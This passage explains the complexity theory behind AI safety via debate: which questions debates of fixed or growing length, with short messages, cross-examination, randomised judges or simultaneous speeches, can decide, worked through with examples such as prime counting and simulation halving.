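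The box that separates level k + 1 from level k holds the final scores of a game that lasts k + 1 moves. With k + 1 messages, the debaters can play the game, and the judge looks up one score. Håstad showed that circuits with too few layers need more gates to evaluate such games than a debate with k messages of polynomial length can supply. One can then build a box that makes every k-message judge fail, each on questions of a different size.

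A random box needs a stronger theorem because nobody can choose its contents to defeat a particular judge. A circuit that errs on only a few rare games might therefore still succeed. To rule this out, Rossman and colleagues had to prove an average-case result, which shows that shallower circuits do badly on typical inputs as well as on the worst ones.

### Whether a long string has an odd number of ones

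A judge who can read a whole string can easily determine its parity, which is whether it has an odd or an even number of ones, but this becomes hard when the string is too long to read. Irving and colleagues discuss questions about inputs too large for the judge to examine in full, such as a 10-gigapixel picture of the sky, where the debaters reveal small parts to the judge.

Suppose the string has N bits and is held in a black box. The judge can look up the bit at any position, but the number of look-ups and the length of each message are both limited to some fixed power of log N. For example, if N is 2¹⁰⁰, a limit of (log₂ N)³ allows a million look-ups in a string of about 10³⁰ bits.

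One message from Alice is not enough to decide whether a string has an odd number of ones. If it were, then for any such string Alice would have a message x that leads the judge to say yes after a million look-ups. Flipping a bit that the judge did not look up makes the number of ones even. But a judge who receives x again looks up the same positions, sees the same bits and says yes, so Alice wins a debate that she should lose.

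With more messages, Bob can direct the judge to other positions, so the proof needs another idea. Suppose Alice writes the last message. She can win from a given transcript if some last message leads the judge to say yes after a few look-ups. Suppose we then reveal most of the string to everyone, choosing the positions and their bits at random. Håstad's *switching lemma* implies that a few look-ups among the hidden bits will almost always show whether Alice has a winning last message. The chance of failure is so small that one choice of positions and bits works for every possible earlier transcript.

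The last message is now unnecessary, because the judge can do those look-ups instead. This may take the judge a lot of time, but only the number of look-ups matters for the argument. If Bob writes last, the same reasoning applies with yes and no exchanged. Repeating this step removes the messages one by one. Each removal divides the number of hidden bits by some power of log N, so if k is fixed and N is large, many bits are still hidden after the last removal. The judge then has no messages to read and looks up only a few of these bits. Flipping a hidden bit that the judge doesn't look up changes the parity but not the verdict, so no debate with k short messages can decide the question.

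Under Håstad's bound, the messages or the judge's reading would have to be roughly N^(1/k) bits long, up to a constant factor. For three messages and a string of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, that is about ten billion bits, and the bound does not rule out debates with messages that long. The proof depends on k staying fixed. If the number of messages can grow with log N, the hidden bits may run out before the messages do, and the proof no longer rules anything out.

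## Debates whose length grows with the question

A debate with short messages can settle whether a very long string has an odd number of ones if the number of messages can grow with the length of the string, but not if that number is fixed. Suppose the judge can look up single bits in a string of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, and Alice says that the number of ones is odd. She must also say whether the number in the first half is odd or even, which commits her to an answer for the second half. If her claim about the whole string is false, her claim about at least one half is false too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 100 rounds they disagree about a single bit, and the judge looks it up.

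Each message is one bit long, so the whole debate takes 200 bits. Under Håstad's bound, a three-message debate on the same string would need about ten billion bits. So when the judge depends on a black box, debates whose number of messages grows with the question can provably decide more than debates with any fixed number. Nobody has proved this for ordinary questions, which the judge can read in full.

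### A fixed number and a growing number

For a family of questions in PH, the number of messages k is the same whatever the size of the question. When the length of a debate can grow, the number of messages may depend on the question's size n, so *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* writes the number of rounds as k(n). This number must stay below some polynomial, such as n². These debates decide exactly the questions in PSPACE, those that need only polynomial memory.

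It is easy to think that PH and PSPACE must be the same. Every question has a definite size, so its debate has a definite number of messages, and PH allows any number. But PH classifies whole families of questions. Take *quantified Boolean formulas*, which have a "there is" or a "for all" in front for each variable:

∃a ∀b ∃c: (a or b) and (not-b or c) and (b or not-c).

Alice sets the ∃ variables and Bob the ∀ variables, in the order written, and Alice wins if every bracket is true. Here she sets a to true, waits for Bob to set b, and gives c the same value as b. She wins whichever value Bob chooses, so the formula is true, and the game takes three messages. A formula with 1,000 alternating variables takes 1,000 messages. For any k, the family contains formulas with more than k alternations.

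In *Beyond NP*, a survey of Larry Stockmeyer's work, Fortnow (2005) recounts how Meyer and Stockmeyer arrived at this family. For each k, they defined Bₖ as the set of true formulas with k alternating groups of variables, starting with ∃. They then combined all these sets into one, Bω. Recognising the formulas in Bω is PSPACE-complete. Each formula belongs to some Bₖ, but nobody knows of a single k that is enough for all of them.

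### Counting primes by halving

Irving and colleagues illustrate a debate whose length grows with the question using the example of counting the primes up to some number. There are 25 primes up to 100, and 15 are no greater than 50. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100. She must also say how many lie between 1 and 50, and the judge subtracts that from 26 to get her count for 51 to 100. Bob then names a half whose count is wrong, and Alice has to split that half.

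| Round | Range | Alice's counts for the two parts | True counts | Bob picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–100 | 15 and 11 | 15 and 10 | 51–100 |
| 2 | 51–100 | 6 and 5 | 6 and 4 | 76–100 |
| 3 | 76–100 | 3 and 2 | 2 and 2 | 76–88 |
| 4 | 76–88 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 1 | 83–88 |
| 5 | 83–88 | 1 and 1 | 1 and 0 | 86–88 |
| 6 | 86–88 | 1 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 86–87 |
| 7 | 86–87 | 0 and 1 | 0 and 0 | 87 |

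Alice is left claiming that 87 is prime. The judge finds that it is 3 × 29 and rules for Bob. Alice could have put the extra prime somewhere else, but she could not have avoided it, because two true counts never add up to a false total. The debate takes seven rounds, or 14 messages, including her opening claim of 26, which she can send with her first split.

If Alice had claimed 25 and given true counts throughout, Bob would have had no false half to pick. But if she had claimed 25 and put only 14 primes in the first half, Bob could have picked that half and won, even though her total was correct. Optimal play rules out this mistake. It also rules out Bob picking a half whose count is right when the other is wrong, which would let Alice win by telling the truth for the rest of the debate.

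There are 2ⁿ numbers of up to n bits, and n rounds are enough to narrow them down to one. When n = 100, there are about 10³⁰ candidates and 100 rounds. Alice writes about 100 counts of roughly 100 bits each, so the transcript is about 10,000 bits long. The judge does 100 subtractions and tests one number for primality. Without a debate, the fastest prime-counting algorithm that Irving and colleagues cite, by Lagarias and Odlyzko, takes roughly 2^(n/2) steps, or about 10¹⁵ when n = 100.

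### Long simulations

The same halving works for a simulation with far more steps than the judge could follow. Suppose the state of a system is a number from 0 to 100, and each step squares it, adds 1 and takes the remainder after division by 101. Starting from 2, the first eight steps give 5, 26, 71, 93, 65, 85, 55 and 97.

Alice claims that the state after eight steps is 96. Asked for the state after four steps, she truthfully says 93, and Bob disputes the second half. She gives 85 for the state after six steps, which is also true, and Bob again disputes the second half. She then gives 55 for the state after seven steps, which leaves only the claim that 55 leads to 96. The judge computes 55² + 1 = 3,026, finds a remainder of 97, and rules for Bob.

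Alice could have lied about the midpoints instead, but that would only have moved the false step, because if both halves of her account were true, the simulation really would lead to 96. A debate over eight steps takes three rounds, and one over 2¹⁰⁰ steps takes 100, provided the state is short enough to write down and the judge can carry out one step.

The protocol fails if the simulation involves chance. Suppose random knocks push a particle left or right with equal probability. Alice could claim that it moved right a million times in a row, and Bob could not point to any single step that was impossible. Irving and colleagues note that writing the random numbers into the question makes the simulation deterministic, so the theorem still covers such simulations. But they doubt that real systems could learn to play the resulting game, especially when small early changes have large effects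 later. They leave finding a more natural protocol as an open problem.

### Why these debates decide exactly PSPACE

In their 1981 paper *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer proved that polynomial-time computations that alternate "there is" and "for all" choices can decide exactly the questions that can be decided with polynomial memory. One direction of their proof uses the same halving as the simulation debate.

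An algorithm that uses s bits of memory, counting everything it has to keep track of, can be in at most 2ˢ states. If it returned to an earlier state, it would repeat the same steps forever, so an algorithm that finishes must do so within 2ˢ steps. Alice claims that the algorithm ends with the answer yes. She writes down the contents of the memory at the end and at the halfway point, Bob picks a half, and they repeat the process on that half. After s rounds, one step is left for the judge to check. Alice writes about s² bits in all. If s is polynomial in n, so is s², and the debate stays within its limits.

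This proves that, with a suitable judge, polynomially many messages can decide any problem in PSPACE, which is Theorem 1 of Irving and colleagues. Their own two-sentence proof uses the textbook result that any PSPACE question can be translated into a quantified Boolean formula. The debaters take turns setting the formula's variables, and the judge checks whether the expression after the quantifiers is true for those values.

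These debates can't decide any question outside PSPACE, though the theorem alone doesn't show this. The reason is that an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins. Suppose a debate has 100 one-bit messages. The algorithm follows one possible debate to the end, runs the judge, records the verdict, then goes back one message and tries the other option. It uses the two verdicts to work out who wins from that point, as in the workshop table, then erases both branches and goes back another message.

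Searching all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible debates would take an impractically long time, but it needs little memory. The algorithm stores only the debate it is currently following, plus a few notes for each message. A transcript of 1,000 messages of 1,000 bits each is a million bits long, or about 125 kilobytes. The judge also needs little memory, because an algorithm that runs for polynomially many steps can use at most a polynomial amount.

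### What a short debate about counting would imply

The prime debate takes n rounds, but a better-designed one might need only ten messages for numbers of any size. Toda's theorem makes such a fixed length unlikely for exact counting in general. To prove that the answer to an NP question is yes, Alice needs only one witness. In a counting problem, she must establish how many witnesses there are, such as how many assignments satisfy a Boolean formula. Toda proved that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide any question in PH if it can consult a black box that solves counting problems exactly.

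Suppose that k messages, with Alice writing first, were enough to decide whether a formula has exactly N satisfying assignments. For a question from level 1,000 of the hierarchy, Alice lists the formulas that Toda's algorithm would send to the box, with the counts she says the box would return. At the end of the debate, the judge runs the algorithm on her counts and checks that it produces those formulas and outputs yes.

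The counts might be false, so Alice and Bob hold a k-message debate about each one. They hold these debates at the same time, with each message containing one part of every debate, and Alice has to win them all. Bob writes nothing between Alice's list and her opening statements, so these form one message. The level-1,000 question therefore takes only k messages. The same argument works at any other level, so the hierarchy would collapse to level k.

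The argument doesn't settle the question for primes, because it requires a counting problem as hard as counting satisfying assignments, and counting primes may be easier.

Approximate counting needs far fewer messages. As Fortnow recounts, Stockmeyer showed that an algorithm with access to a box that answers level-two questions can estimate the number of witnesses to within 1%, or any error that shrinks only polynomially with n. Everything such an algorithm can decide lies in level three, so three messages are enough to settle whether its estimate exceeds a given number. Counting is difficult when the count must be exact, as in the example where Alice was off by one prime.

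Irving and colleagues write that counting problems form a class, #P, that is *strictly* contained in PSPACE. Counting needs only polynomial memory, because an algorithm can go through the candidates one at a time and keep a running total. But #P consists of functions whose values are numbers, while PSPACE consists of yes-or-no questions, so one can't literally contain the other. It is more natural to compare PSPACE with the class of questions that a polynomial-time algorithm can decide when given a box that solves counting problems.

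Nobody has proved that PSPACE is larger than this class. Since the class contains P, such a proof would also show that P ≠ PSPACE, which remains unproved. As evidence that this was still open in late 2026, Fortnow's Computational Complexity post of 24 November called VP ≠ VNP the most important complexity result of the year so far, and a proof that P ≠ PSPACE would surely have ranked higher. The strict inclusion in the 2018 paper is therefore a conjecture, though it may well be right, and Theorem 1 doesn't depend on it.

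### If PH and PSPACE were equal

A debate of fixed length is a special case of one whose length may grow, so PSPACE contains all of PH. If the two classes were equal, the hierarchy would collapse. The problem of recognising true quantified formulas would then be at some level of PH, say level seven. Since every PSPACE question translates into a question about one of these formulas, a debate of seven messages could decide every PSPACE question, including those from level eight upwards.

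If the levels of the polynomial hierarchy all differ, as most theorists expect, no fixed number of messages is enough to decide quantified formulas. The converse doesn't follow, because the hierarchy could collapse to level two while PSPACE remained larger. A third message would then add nothing, but letting the number of messages grow with the question would still allow debates to decide more questions.

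### Lengths in between, and longer ones

Chandra and colleagues define the number of alternations as a function of n, the length of the question, so their definition also covers debate lengths between a constant and a polynomial. One such length is log₂ n, which is about 10 messages for a question of 1,000 symbols and 20 for one of a million. Debates of this length decide everything in PH, because log₂ n eventually exceeds any fixed number of messages and the judge can store the answers to the finitely many shorter questions. It is unknown whether they decide more than PH or less than PSPACE.

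That stored list would be wholly impractical. If k is 50, log₂ n doesn't reach k until the question has about 10¹⁵ symbols. On any shorter question, a debate fixed at k turns is longer than one that grows as log₂ n.

A natural question for a debate of roughly this length is how many groups of ten mutual friends there are among 1,000 people. There are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups. Number the people from 1 to 1,000. Alice says, for each person, how many of the groups have that person as their lowest-numbered member. Bob picks a count he disputes, and Alice breaks it down by the second-lowest member. After ten rounds one group is left, and the judge checks 45 pairs. For groups of 20 among a million people, the same method takes 20 rounds. (Alice's messages are long here because she splits the total into many parts instead of two.)

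Even if PH collapsed, debates with log₂ n messages might still decide more than PH, because the collapse proof works only for a fixed number of rewritings. If each rewriting squared the length of the messages, log₂ n rewritings would increase it from n to nⁿ, which is not polynomial.

Irving and colleagues also see a drawback in logarithmic length. Even a simple question, such as the mean of a large data set, forces the debaters to narrow down repeatedly to smaller subsets, which takes about 20 rounds of halving for a million records. The judge also has to understand how the debaters describe each subset. This drawback matters only when the judge can't go through all the data alone, since a judge who can do so could calculate the mean without a debate.

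Some games can last longer than any polynomial limit. Irving and colleagues list *turn-limited* Go among their PSPACE examples, and the limit is necessary. Fortnow points out that the rules of checkers, extended to boards of any size, don't keep the number of turns polynomial. In 1984 Robson proved that deciding who wins this version is complete for exponential time, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it, even if P equals NP. Chandra and colleagues' results explain why these longer games are harder. If the position always fits in polynomial memory but play can go on for exponentially many moves, games can express every question decidable in exponential time. A polynomial-time judge couldn't read the record of a game that long.

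Real debates need a length limit too, and some questions will exceed it. For a debate of at most 100 moves about who wins a game, Irving and colleagues suggest letting Alice claim that the game is too long to settle. The two then play the game, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to hold out. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the debate could have settled the question. Otherwise, Alice's claim stands. This again assumes strong play, because if Bob overlooks a quick win, a game that the debate could have settled will seem too long.

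## How message length and the judge's reading trade against the number of messages

In the workshop debate, Alice buys machines, Bob decides which of them fail, and Alice writes a schedule for the rest. Suppose she buys 100 machines and exactly one will fail. Bob then has only 100 possible messages, so Alice can write 100 schedules at the start, one for each breakdown, and the judge can check them all. The debate now needs one message instead of three, and the question is in NP. If ten machines fail, there are about 1.7 × 10¹³ combinations. Alice can't write a schedule for each, so she has to wait for Bob's message before writing one.

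### Short messages do not raise the level

Call a message short if it has c log₂ n bits for some fixed c. It then has only n^c possible versions, which is polynomial in n. If a short message ends the debate, the judge can do without it and try every version alone. If it comes earlier, the other debater can prepare a reply to every version in advance, as Alice did with the schedules. In symbols, when i is short, the formula

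∃x ∀i ∃z H(q, x, i, z) = 1

needs only one message. Alice writes x together with a list containing a reply z for each i, and the judge checks the whole list.

Removing Bob's short message leaves two of Alice's long messages side by side, and these count as one, so the level depends only on how often the long messages switch from one debater to the other. Each removal can make the other messages n^c times longer, so the argument works for any fixed number of short messages but not for a number that grows with the length of the question. In the halving debates, Bob writes one bit per round, but over 100 rounds he has 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of choices, too many for Alice to prepare for.

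*Alternating Hierarchies for Time-Space Tradeoffs* uses a restriction of this kind. It limits the size of the "for all" choices in a hierarchy of linear-time computations, and every level of the restricted hierarchy lies inside NP.

Condon and colleagues give another example of how much message length matters. Their judge uses no randomness and must choose which parts of the debate to read based on the question alone. These debates decide everything in PH if the judge reads a fixed number of whole messages, but only P if it reads a fixed number of bits. In the second case, only those few bits can affect the verdict, so the judge could try all their possible values and work out the winner without a debate.

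The most useful short message is a pointer. Bob needs only 20 bits to pick out one line in a million-line proof. The judge can then skip the other lines, and the debate stays at the same level.

### Longer lists and fewer rounds

In the halving debate about a long simulation, Alice gives one midpoint per round. She could instead divide the computation into B equal intervals and write down the state at each boundary. Bob then picks an interval whose starting state does not lead to its final state, and Alice divides that interval in the same way. Each round makes the disputed part B times shorter, so a computation of T steps takes log T / log B rounds, rounded up. Here are the figures for T = 10¹² when each state takes 10,000 bits to write down.

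| Intervals per list | Rounds | Alice writes per round | Alice writes in total | Bob's pointer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 10⁴ bits | 4 × 10⁵ bits | 1 bit |
| 1,000 | 4 | 10⁷ bits | 4 × 10⁷ bits | 10 bits |
| 10⁶ | 2 | 10¹⁰ bits | 2 × 10¹⁰ bits | 20 bits |
| 10¹² | 1 | 10¹⁶ bits | 10¹⁶ bits | 40 bits |

With halving, Alice writes about 50 kilobytes over 40 rounds, but she would have to write more than a petabyte to finish in one round. Irving and colleagues suggest also halving ordinary arguments that seem too long to shorten. One side states what the first half establishes, and the debaters then choose which half to discuss.

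Longer lists help much less when T is exponential. If n = 1,000 and the computation takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, halving takes 1,000 rounds. Lists of a million intervals, which is n², reduce this to 51. With lists of polynomial length, the number of rounds still grows roughly like n / log n, so this method never gets down to a constant number of rounds.

Bob can save messages by replying with a list of his own. When he disputes an interval, he lists the states he says the computation passes through there, and his list must end in a different state from Alice's. Alice then has to find a false interval in his list. If Alice's list was true, Bob's ending is false, so his list contains an error. If her list was false, Bob can choose a false interval and give the true states, leaving her nothing to dispute. Splitting twice into a million intervals then takes three messages instead of four. This works only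 if the computation is deterministic, so that each state leads to only one ending.

Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions on behalf of the Ethereum blockchain, already uses a dispute game of this type. When parties disagree about the result of a computation, they narrow the dispute down to one instruction, and a program on Ethereum checks it. Arbitrum's classic protocol let the defender split a claim into K parts at once. The current protocol goes back to halving, but any number of parties can take part without waiting for each other's turns. Participants post short cryptographic commitments instead of full states, so a long list takes less communication than Alice's does in the table. The theorems about debate can't rely on such commitments, because a debater with unlimited computing power could find two states with the same commitment.

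### How much work two messages save

So far, the debaters have continued until only one step was in dispute. They can stop earlier if the judge has time to run a longer interval. Suppose a computation takes t steps and its state fits in s bits. Alice divides it into b intervals and writes down the states at the boundaries, which takes about bs bits. Bob picks an interval, and the judge runs its t/b steps. If writing or reading a bit counts as one step, the total work is about

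bs + t/b.

A larger b makes Alice's message longer and the judge's run shorter. The sum of the two lengths is smallest when they are equal, at b = √(t/s), where each is √(ts). For t = 10¹² and s = 10⁴, Alice uses 10,000 intervals and writes about 10⁸ bits, and the judge runs 10⁸ steps, so two messages reduce the total from a trillion steps to about 200 million.

More rounds reduce the work further. Three rounds of 100 intervals each reduce the total to about four million, and seven rounds of ten intervals each reduce it to about 800,000. The total can't fall below s, because Alice has to write down at least one state.

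Fortnow and van Melkebeek (2000), in *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Nondeterministic Computation*, trace the idea of splitting a computation this way to Nepomnjaščiĭ and note its importance in later work by Kannan and by Fortnow. They use it to prove limits on algorithms. A simpler version of their argument, which they adapt from Lipton and Viglas, runs as follows.

Assume that whenever one message and a check of about n steps can settle a question, some algorithm can settle it alone in nᵃ steps with very little memory. If Bob can settle a question with one message and a check of n² steps, the algorithm can then settle it in n²ᵃ steps. Alice can divide those steps into nᵃ intervals, and Bob needs about nᵃ steps to expose a false one. By the assumption, an algorithm can do Bob's part in about n^(a²) steps, so Alice's message alone now settles the question in roughly that time, which is less than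 n² if a is less than √2. But moving the message from one side to the other provably cannot always save time, so a must be at least √2. Fortnow and van Melkebeek improved on this by changing the order of the choices. They proved that no algorithm solves satisfiability in nᵃ steps with that little memory if a is below the golden ratio, about 1.618.

Complexity classes are too coarse to show savings of this size. If t is polynomial in n, the question is in P with or without a debate, even if the judge has time for 10⁸ steps but not 10¹². If t is 2ⁿ and s is small, two messages reduce the work to about 2^(n/2), which is still exponential. With j rounds, the work falls to roughly the (j + 1)th root of t, which for any fixed j is still polynomial if t is polynomial and exponential if t is exponential.

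### Cross-examination

In the two-message debate, Alice writes 10⁸ bits, but the judge needs to read only the two states at the ends of the interval Bob picks. *Cross-examination* takes this further by having Alice write out the whole computation. Bob then points to one alleged error, and the judge checks only that place.

Suppose the question is whether the string 1010 has an odd number of ones, and a circuit of three gates computes the answer. Each gate outputs 1 if its two inputs differ. Gate A compares the first two bits, gate B compares the last two, and gate C compares the outputs of A and B. The true outputs are 1, 1 and 0, so the number of ones is even.

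Alice argues that it is odd, so she wants gate C to output 1. If she writes 1, 1, 1, Bob points to C, because its inputs are equal. If she writes 1, 0, 1, C is consistent with its inputs, but Bob points to B, because the last two bits of the string differ. If she writes the true outputs, Bob points to the 0 at gate C, which contradicts her answer.

The judge reads Bob's pointer, the value Alice gave for that gate and the gate's two inputs. If the circuit has m gates, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is the bound Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove. A string of a million bits needs 999,999 of these gates, so the pointer takes 20 bits and the judge reads 23 in all.

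Brown-Cohen and colleagues also describe a debate for circuits made of AND and OR gates in which nobody has to write out the whole circuit. The debaters start at the output and work down. At each OR gate, Alice names an input that she says is 1, and at each AND gate, Bob names an input that he says is 0. When they reach a bit of the question, the judge looks it up. For a circuit of a million gates whose longest path passes through 1,000 alternating gates, the two methods compare as follows.

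| Method | Messages | Bits written | Bits the judge reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working down from the output | up to 1,000 | up to 1,000 | up to 1,001 |
| Cross-examination | 2 | about 1 million | 23 |

The judge reads far less with cross-examination than with working down, but the transcript is about a thousand times longer. If the longest path had only 20 gates, the judge would read at most 21 bits with working down, slightly fewer than with cross-examination.

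### The fewest bits a judge can read

Brown-Cohen and colleagues define the *debate query complexity* of a question as the smallest number of bits, counting both the question and the debate, that a judge must read to decide it correctly. The judge reads one bit at a time and can use its value to choose which bit to read next.

To decide whether a string of a million bits has an odd number of ones, the judge has to read at least 20 bits. The first bit the judge reads is in a fixed place, the second is in one of two places depending on the first, the third is in one of four, and so on. A judge who reads ℓ bits therefore has at most 2^ℓ − 1 possible places to look. If some bit of the string is not among them, flipping it can never change the winner, even though it changes the right answer. All million bits must therefore be among the possible places, which requires ℓ to be at least 20. Cross-examination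 needs 23 bits, so it is at most three bits from the best possible.

Letting the judge choose at random which places to read hardly helps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that a judge who may give the wrong verdict a third of the time still has to read at least log₂ n − 3 bits when every bit of an n-bit question matters. That is 17 bits for a million-bit question. Their proof uses two questions that differ in one bit and have opposite answers. If each debater plays as the honest side would on the question that favours them, the same transcript fits both questions. A judge who doesn't read the differing bit then has to give the same verdict on both, so one verdict is wrong.

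They conclude that a million-bit question takes around 20 reads "regardless of the computational complexity" of the problem. This is too strong, because 20 is only the lower limit. Under cross-examination, the number of bits the judge reads also depends on the size of the circuit. If the circuit has n³ gates, which is 10¹⁸ for a million-bit question, the judge reads 63 bits. That is still very little, but Alice has to write 10¹⁸ bits.

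A better-designed debate might need fewer than 63, and proving otherwise would be hard. By the cross-examination bound, a proof that a particular question in NP requires log₂ n + 6 bits of reading would also prove that its circuits need at least 8n gates. The best circuit lower bound that Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite is about 5n.

### Little reading in a long debate

Cross-examination can also replace most of a judge's work at the end of a longer debate. Suppose a polynomial-time judge decides a PSPACE question after reading the whole transcript. We can turn this judge's computation into a circuit with polynomially many gates. After the debate, Alice writes out every gate's value and Bob points to a gate he says is wrong. A new judge checks that gate, looking up its inputs in Alice's list, the earlier transcript or the question. Identifying one of polynomially many gates takes O(log n)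 bits, so the new judge reads only O(log n) bits in total.

The number of messages does not fall. For a quantified formula with 1,000 alternating variables, the debaters still write 1,000 messages to set the variables before Alice can write out the values of the brackets and Bob can dispute one of them.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove the converse, so debates in which the judge reads O(log n) bits can decide exactly the questions in the class PSPACE/poly. An algorithm can decide these questions with polynomial memory if it also receives an "advice" string of polynomial length, which may depend on n but not on the particular question.

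The advice describes the judge. If the judge reads at most a log₂ n bits, there are fewer than nᵃ possible places to look, so a table of polynomial length can list where the judge looks next after each sequence of bits. The debaters can also leave out any round in which the judge would never look. If an honest debater had planned to base a later message on what the opponent wrote in that round, the debater can pretend that the opponent wrote 0. The original strategy had to beat an opponent who did so, so it still wins. The shortened debate has polynomially many messages, and an algorithm with polynomial memory can work out who wins it.

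In their introduction, Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that any question debate can decide needs "only O(log n) steps". A step here is one bit that the judge reads, whereas a step in the 2018 table is a message. The theorem puts no such limit on the number of messages.

### One extra message

Adding one message to a k-message debate is enough to reduce the judge's reading to O(log n) bits. The debater who wrote last adds the judge's whole computation to that message, and the other debater replies with a pointer to an error.

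In the debate about shortening a program, the judge has to run both programs on Bob's input. Bob can spare the judge this work by writing out both runs along with his input, and Alice can then point to a mistake in them. If each run takes a million steps, her pointer is only a few dozen bits long. The debate now has three messages, but the question stays in Σ₂P because Alice's pointer is short. In the same way, a debate about a question in NP becomes a two-message debate in which Bob only points, and it still decides only questions in NP.

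The number of bits the judge reads depends on the details of the question. Suppose a formula has a million brackets, each containing three of 300,000 variables, and Alice says it is satisfiable. She writes out the variables' values, and Bob points to a bracket that he says is false. The judge reads 20 bits to locate the bracket and three bits for the values of its variables. The judge also has to read the bracket's contents, which take 19 bits for each variable's name and one bit for each possible "not". This adds 60 bits, for a total of 83.

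The debaters can write out the judge's computation only if they know exactly how the judge reaches a verdict. They know this when the judge is an algorithm, but no one can write down the circuit a human judge uses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when the judge is a large language model or another system whose workings the debaters can't use.

### Judges who check a few random bits

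A judge who uses randomness can read even less of the debate. Condon and colleagues proved that debates still decide exactly PSPACE if the judge flips O(log n) coins and reads a fixed number of bits of the debate, no matter how large n is. They call this a *probabilistically checkable debate system*. Alice can ensure that the judge always rules for her when the answer is yes, and Bob can keep the chance of a wrong verdict to at most one half when the answer is no. Repeating the check lowers that chance.

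A fixed number of bits is consistent with the lower limit of about log₂ n because the two results measure different things. Condon and colleagues let the judge read the whole question but count only the bits of the debate. By their count, deciding whether a string has an odd number of ones takes zero bits, because the judge can read the string and ignore the debaters.

The first construction is a debate in which the judge reads a few whole messages. The debaters argue about a quantified formula, and each message records the choices its author has made so far in reply to the opponent's challenges. If both play honestly, the final two messages contain a complete setting of the variables, and the judge checks whether it makes the formula true. A debater who is losing can stall by changing the record, so that the final messages agree on only part of a setting. The judge then picks an earlier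 pair of messages at random and compares it with the final pair. With n variables and g messages, the judge fails to catch cheating by Alice, one of the debaters, with probability at most 2(n − 1)/(g − 3). For 1,000 variables, about 40,000 messages bring this bound down to 5%. The ordinary debate needs only 1,000 messages, so this construction reduces the judge's reading by having the debaters write far more messages.

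Another change lets the judge read only a few bits instead of whole messages. The debaters write their messages in an error-correcting code, which makes any two different messages differ in many places. Alice then adds a final message containing a proof, in a specially redundant format, that the original judge would have ruled for her. If the proof is false, the judge has a good chance of detecting this by checking a few randomly chosen bits. This adds one message to a debate in which Bob would otherwise have sent the last message.

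If the number of messages is fixed, even that addition can sometimes be avoided. Drucker cites Ko and Lin's result that for every family of questions at level k, either the family or its negation has a checkable debate with k messages. When the side arguing for yes writes last, the proof fits into its last message. Otherwise, negating the question makes the last writer the side arguing for yes.

Having the judge read only a fixed number of bits makes the transcript longer. According to Drucker, the approach of Condon and colleagues seems to cube the size of the original problem at best, which would turn a million bits into 10¹⁸. One reason is that the debaters keep repeating earlier moves. Drucker instead has them use a code designed for conversations over a noisy line, which protects the whole exchange without repetition. The transcript then exceeds the size of the original judge's circuit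 by only a few logarithmic factors, and the new judge still reads a fixed number of bits.

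## Simultaneous speeches and judges who use chance

The proof that k messages decide exactly level k assumes that the debaters take turns, that each can read all earlier messages, and that the judge uses no randomness. If one of these rules changes, the same number of messages may decide more or fewer questions.

### One simultaneous round

In a simultaneous round, Alice and Bob each write a statement before seeing the other's. In the earlier game, each writes one bit and Alice wins if the bits differ. If they write simultaneously, neither has a bit that is sure to win, so a debate with that judge does not decide any question.

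A simultaneous round decides a question only if the side with the truth has a statement that wins whatever the other side writes. If the answer is yes, some x must give H(q, x, y) = 1 for every y, and if the answer is no, some y must give H(q, x, y) = 0 for every x. The families of questions for which some polynomial-time judge H meets both conditions form the class S₂P. Canetti introduced this class, and so did Russell and Sundaram in *Symmetric Alternation Captures BPP* (1995). According to *Exponential-Size Circuit Complexity is Comeager in Symmetric Exponential Time* (2026), Canetti worked independently of Russell and Sundaram, and their definitions are different but equivalent.

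S₂P contains both NP and coNP because, as at level two, the judge can ignore either debater.

The class of questions that simultaneous speeches can decide also lies inside both classes at level two. If Alice has a statement that beats everything Bob could write, it still wins when Bob reads it before writing his own. If Bob has a statement that beats everything Alice could write, Alice has no winning first message. The same judge therefore decides the question when Alice writes first, and by the same reasoning when Bob does.

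### Stronger than one advocate

Suppose the question is whether the largest group of mutual friends on Facebook has an odd number of members. Alice and Bob each submit a list of people. The judge throws out any list that includes two people who aren't friends, takes the longest list left and rules for Alice if its length is odd. If the largest group has 301 members, Alice lists them. Bob can't submit a longer valid list, and another list of 301 would give the same verdict. Alice's list alone wouldn't have shown the judge that no larger group exists.

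Russell and Sundaram proved a more general result, which covers any question an algorithm can answer by consulting a box that answers NP questions, where each query may depend on the earlier answers. Alice and Bob each write out a complete run of the algorithm and attach a witness to every "yes" from the box. If their runs end differently, the first difference must be in one of the box's answers, because the algorithm fixes every other step. At that point, one debater has written "yes" and the other "no" to the same NP question. The judge checks the witness for "yes" and rules for the debater who supplied it if it is valid, and for the other debater if it isn't.

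One simultaneous round decides a larger class of questions than one advocate does, unless NP = coNP. S₂P contains coNP, so if S₂P were no larger than NP, all of coNP would be in NP.

### Probably weaker than a claim and a reply

In the debate about shortening a program, Bob reads Alice's program and then names an input on which it fails. In a simultaneous round, he can't read her program first, so he would need a list of inputs such that every shorter program she might write fails on at least one of them. There may be no such list of polynomial length.

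There is also a general reason to expect S₂P to be smaller than Σ₂P. Swapping the yes and no answers leaves S₂P unchanged but turns Σ₂P into Π₂P. If S₂P equalled Σ₂P, then Σ₂P would equal Π₂P and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

Cai proved a tighter upper limit by showing that S₂P lies inside ZPP^NP, and *Oblivious Complexity Classes Revisited* (2025) describes this limit as the best known. ZPP^NP is the class of questions that an algorithm can answer using coin flips and a box that answers NP questions. The algorithm must never give a wrong answer and must run in polynomial time on average.

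It is less clear whether S₂P is smaller than the overlap of Σ₂P and Π₂P. Russell and Sundaram constructed a black box that separates them, but only for judges whose verdict never changes from yes to no when strings are added to the box. They left the unrestricted case open.

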